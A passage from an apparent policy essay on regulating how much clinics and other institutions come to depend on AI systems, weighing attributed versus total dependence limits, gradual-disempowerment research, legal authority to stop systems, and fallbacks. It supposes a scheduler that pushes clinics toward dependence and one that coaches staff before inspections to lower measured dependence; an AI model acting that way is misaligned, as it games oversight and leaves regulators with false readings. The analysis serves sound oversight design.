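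If 90 per cent of each year's dependence carries over to the next, a system that uses its whole allowance of 1 every year will eventually add 10. In general, if a share r carries over, a yearly limit of A permits a long-run contribution of A / (1 − r). To hold that contribution to 1, the regulator would have to set the yearly limit at 0.1, or at 0.02 if the share were 98 per cent. A limit of 0.02 is far smaller than the error in any estimate discussed so far.

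The obvious fix is to keep the original baseline and a running total of the dependence added since then, though this requires a longer simulation. The total would also have to carry over from each version of a product to the next. Otherwise, a vendor that released a new scheduler every January could truthfully report that no version had added more than 0.5. Even then, ten vendors serving the same group of clinics could each stay within the limit while their combined effect exceeded it.

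### The case for a total limit

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published case for looking at total dependence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, for example, and governments that rely on taxing workers have reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI takes over most work, institutions could lose their reason to serve people even if no AI system seeks power.

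Competition drives the process, because firms that keep close human oversight fall behind firms that delegate more. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and later with AI working alone. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can occur even while each AI system meets its own specification. A limit on attributed dependence is one such specification, so every scheduler could meet it while the drift continued.

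They also describe a loss that begins before a system arrives. Firms and workers invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, so a college might close its course for booking clerks two years before the local clinics buy an AI scheduler. If the baseline is set at deployment, it already reflects the closure, so the loss attributed to the system would leave the closure out.

Their concern is human influence, though, which differs from the harm of losing a system people depend on. If clinics could switch freely among five AI schedulers, losing any one of them would do little harm, even if no human in the region had written a rota for years. A limit on total dependence would address their concern only if it covered the loss of all such systems together.

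Kulveit and colleagues don't propose a ceiling on that loss. They suggest measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. They also list the level at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question, so their work gives a regulator a reason to choose L but no figure for it.

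### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as a passive recipient of technology and include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck for protection against AI in 2023. Workers displaced by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States may follow different paths and not reach the same outcome.

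This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is the likely default, but a weaker one to preparing for it. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Both papers rely on mechanisms and historical examples, and neither measures how strong the opposing pressures are.

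Resistance gets harder as dependence grows. A strike against a clinic's AI scheduler has little force if the clinic can't open without it. Jedlička also expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could become a political bloc that defends it. A limit on dependence would protect people's ability to push back, so it is worth having even if one thinks they will probably do so.

### The case against a total limit

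Suppose a regulator sets a total limit of 7 for the clinics. With the push, the cost passes 7 in the fifth year. With a neutral system, it passes 7 in the tenth year, and all the growth comes from clinics that chose to use a good product more. The rule treats both systems the same way, only at different times.

To stay at 7, the neutral system would have to remove 0.3 a year, for example by turning clinics away. So a verifier applying the rule over ten years would reject a scheduler that left the clinics alone and approve one that interfered with their decisions. The starting-state baseline has the same flaw, except that here the system may let dependence grow for a while before it has reason to interfere.

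A total limit can also penalize the wrong product. If it covers dependence on all AI scheduling and the clinics are already at 7.5, a new product would fail on its first day, no matter how easily it let staff take back their work. The limit would then favor the older vendors whose products had created the problem.

These objections apply to a limit that the AI system itself must satisfy. They are much weaker if the limit is a signal to people, who can restrict sales, pay for training or decide that the clinics are happy as they are.

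### A mixed rule

A specification could therefore use both measures, making the system responsible for one and people for the other. The system would have to keep attributed dependence within a limit, measured from a baseline set at first deployment. A threshold on total dependence would require people to make a decision, but would place no duty on the system. Parts of this arrangement already exist in publications and in law, but none of the works discussed here combines them, and nobody has tested the combination.

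The threshold has to be well below the level the regulator wants to avoid. Suppose the aim is to keep the clinics' cost below 7, inspectors measure it once a year, and any remedy takes a year to work. If a reading is just below the threshold, the cost can grow for a year before the next inspection and another year before the remedy takes effect. If the push continues, the threshold must be about 5.1, because a cost of 5.1 would rise to 6.1 after one year and 7.0 after two. The clinics would cross that threshold in the third year.

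The officials could freeze new tasks instead of switching the system off. A freeze would stop both the push and all adoption, including the tenth that grows with reliance, and leave only the four-fifths of the cost that carries over. The clinics' cost would fall from 5.52 to 4.42 in a year, and no clinic would lose a service it already had. A freeze would also be a safer default than a shutdown if the officials failed to decide by a deadline. Other remedies include making records portable and hiring clerks.

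### Who acts

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume. Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. The means missing for a stop were mostly technical for physical harms, but mostly legal or institutional for economic and societal harms. Dependence is an economic harm, so giving somebody the authority to stop a system would probably help more than improving the technical means of stopping it.

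The clinics are poorly placed to hold that authority. The EU's AI Act requires a firm using a high-risk system to suspend it if the firm has reason to think that even proper use may present a risk. Perez objects that this leaves the regulated party to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. A dependent clinic's income would depend on its own judgment, and it could suspend only its own use. The vendor has an even clearer interest in keeping the system in use.

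American proposals would give the state more power, but mostly in emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident, which probably wouldn't include a slow rise in dependence. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible in an emergency, but it also means that the legal argument for leaving a system on gets stronger as society depends on it more, so an authority that could act only once society depended heavily on a system would act too late.

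Financial regulation offers a better model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes British rules under which banks must identify their important services, set the longest disruption each could tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions. The rules apply regardless of why a bank came to rely on something, or whether it is an AI model or a database. The Treasury can also designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system as "critical third parties", which brings them under direct supervision. Neither rule caps dependence. Both place the duty on firms and suppliers, whereas the mixed rule would place it on the software. A health regulator could set similar rules for clinics.

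Officials also need enough independent knowledge to decide. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as a bottleneck, delegate more, and lose the ability to contest what they have delegated. A regulator that asked an AI system whether clinics relied too much on AI would already have lost that ability.

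### On what evidence

In nearly all the instruments that Perez surveyed, the information that can lead to a stop comes from the regulated firm. Hospitals and banks often notice trouble before a model's supplier does, but they can't inspect the model. Dependence is an exception because most of the evidence is in the clinics. An inspector can count the staff who can still write a rota and watch what happens when a clinic runs for a day without the scheduler.

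The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows why it helps to agree on the evidence beforehand. The government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but, as Perez recounts, disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. If a regulator published the threshold and the method of measurement in advance, any dispute over a reading would at least concern the same number.

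Inspectors would have to add up uses that look harmless separately. In one of Shelby's examples, a single model provider supplies a bank's customer-service assistant, several office tools and a program that reads documents for new accounts. Perhaps none of these is critical, but the bank would lose them all at once if the provider failed. No firm can see how many others in its industry share its supplier, so only a regulator could measure dependence across the industry.

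Vendors and their systems would have a reason to keep measured dependence low without reducing actual dependence. A scheduling system with access to the inspection date could coach receptionists for it during the week before. Surprise inspections would help, and the limit on the system's conduct should separately forbid interference with measurement.

### Whether fallbacks lower the cost

A fallback is a way of keeping a service going without the system. The dependence cost is defined as On − Off, so a working fallback lowers it by raising Off. Clinic B from the earlier example earns £120,000 a month with the scheduler and £90,000 during a suspension. Suppose it keeps a part-time booking clerk for £4,000 a month, who would let it earn £110,000 during a suspension, after paying her wages. With the scheduler running, it would earn £116,000 after her wages, so the dependence cost falls from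 £30,000 to £6,000 without anyone having to work out who caused the original £30,000.

The clinic would probably not hire the clerk voluntarily. She costs £4,000 in every normal month and saves £20,000 in a month of suspension, so she pays for herself only if the regulator suspends the system more than one month in six. Most of the benefit goes to everyone who wants the off switch to remain usable. A rival without a clerk could also charge less, which is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. A regulator would have to require every clinic to keep a fallback, or pay for the fallbacks itself.

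Shelby warns that many fallbacks exist only on paper. Human oversight counts as a fallback only if the people are still in their jobs, still know how to do the work and practise it often enough. If a firm has let its manual process decay, the fallback is "fictional". A bank that keeps a call centre behind its AI assistant has a real fallback, but gradually loses it if it cuts the centre's staff each year, even though its risk register stays the same. A drill would expose both failures, though Shelby's framework rests on illustrative cases rather than a trial.

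How much practice staff need is uncertain. Park and colleagues predict that reserving 20 per cent of tasks for unaided work would preserve 92 per cent more capability than remained in their simulation without that rule, and that periodic AI failures would raise capability 2.7-fold. But under their own basic equation, people who do a fifth of their work unaided stay skilled only if they learn about four times as fast as they forget. The rates they fitted to school mathematics scores are 0.013 for learning and 0.004 for forgetting, a ratio of 3.25. At those rates, even with the 20 per cent rule, skill would fall to about 4 per cent of its maximum. At the top of their uncertainty range for learning, it would settle at about 59 per cent. A regulator should therefore set the amount of practice by testing receptionists rather than by adopting the 20 per cent figure.

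Fallbacks also affect how permanent the damage could be. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence combined with the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. Clinics that keep a few competent clerks may still depend heavily on AI, but those clerks can train others.
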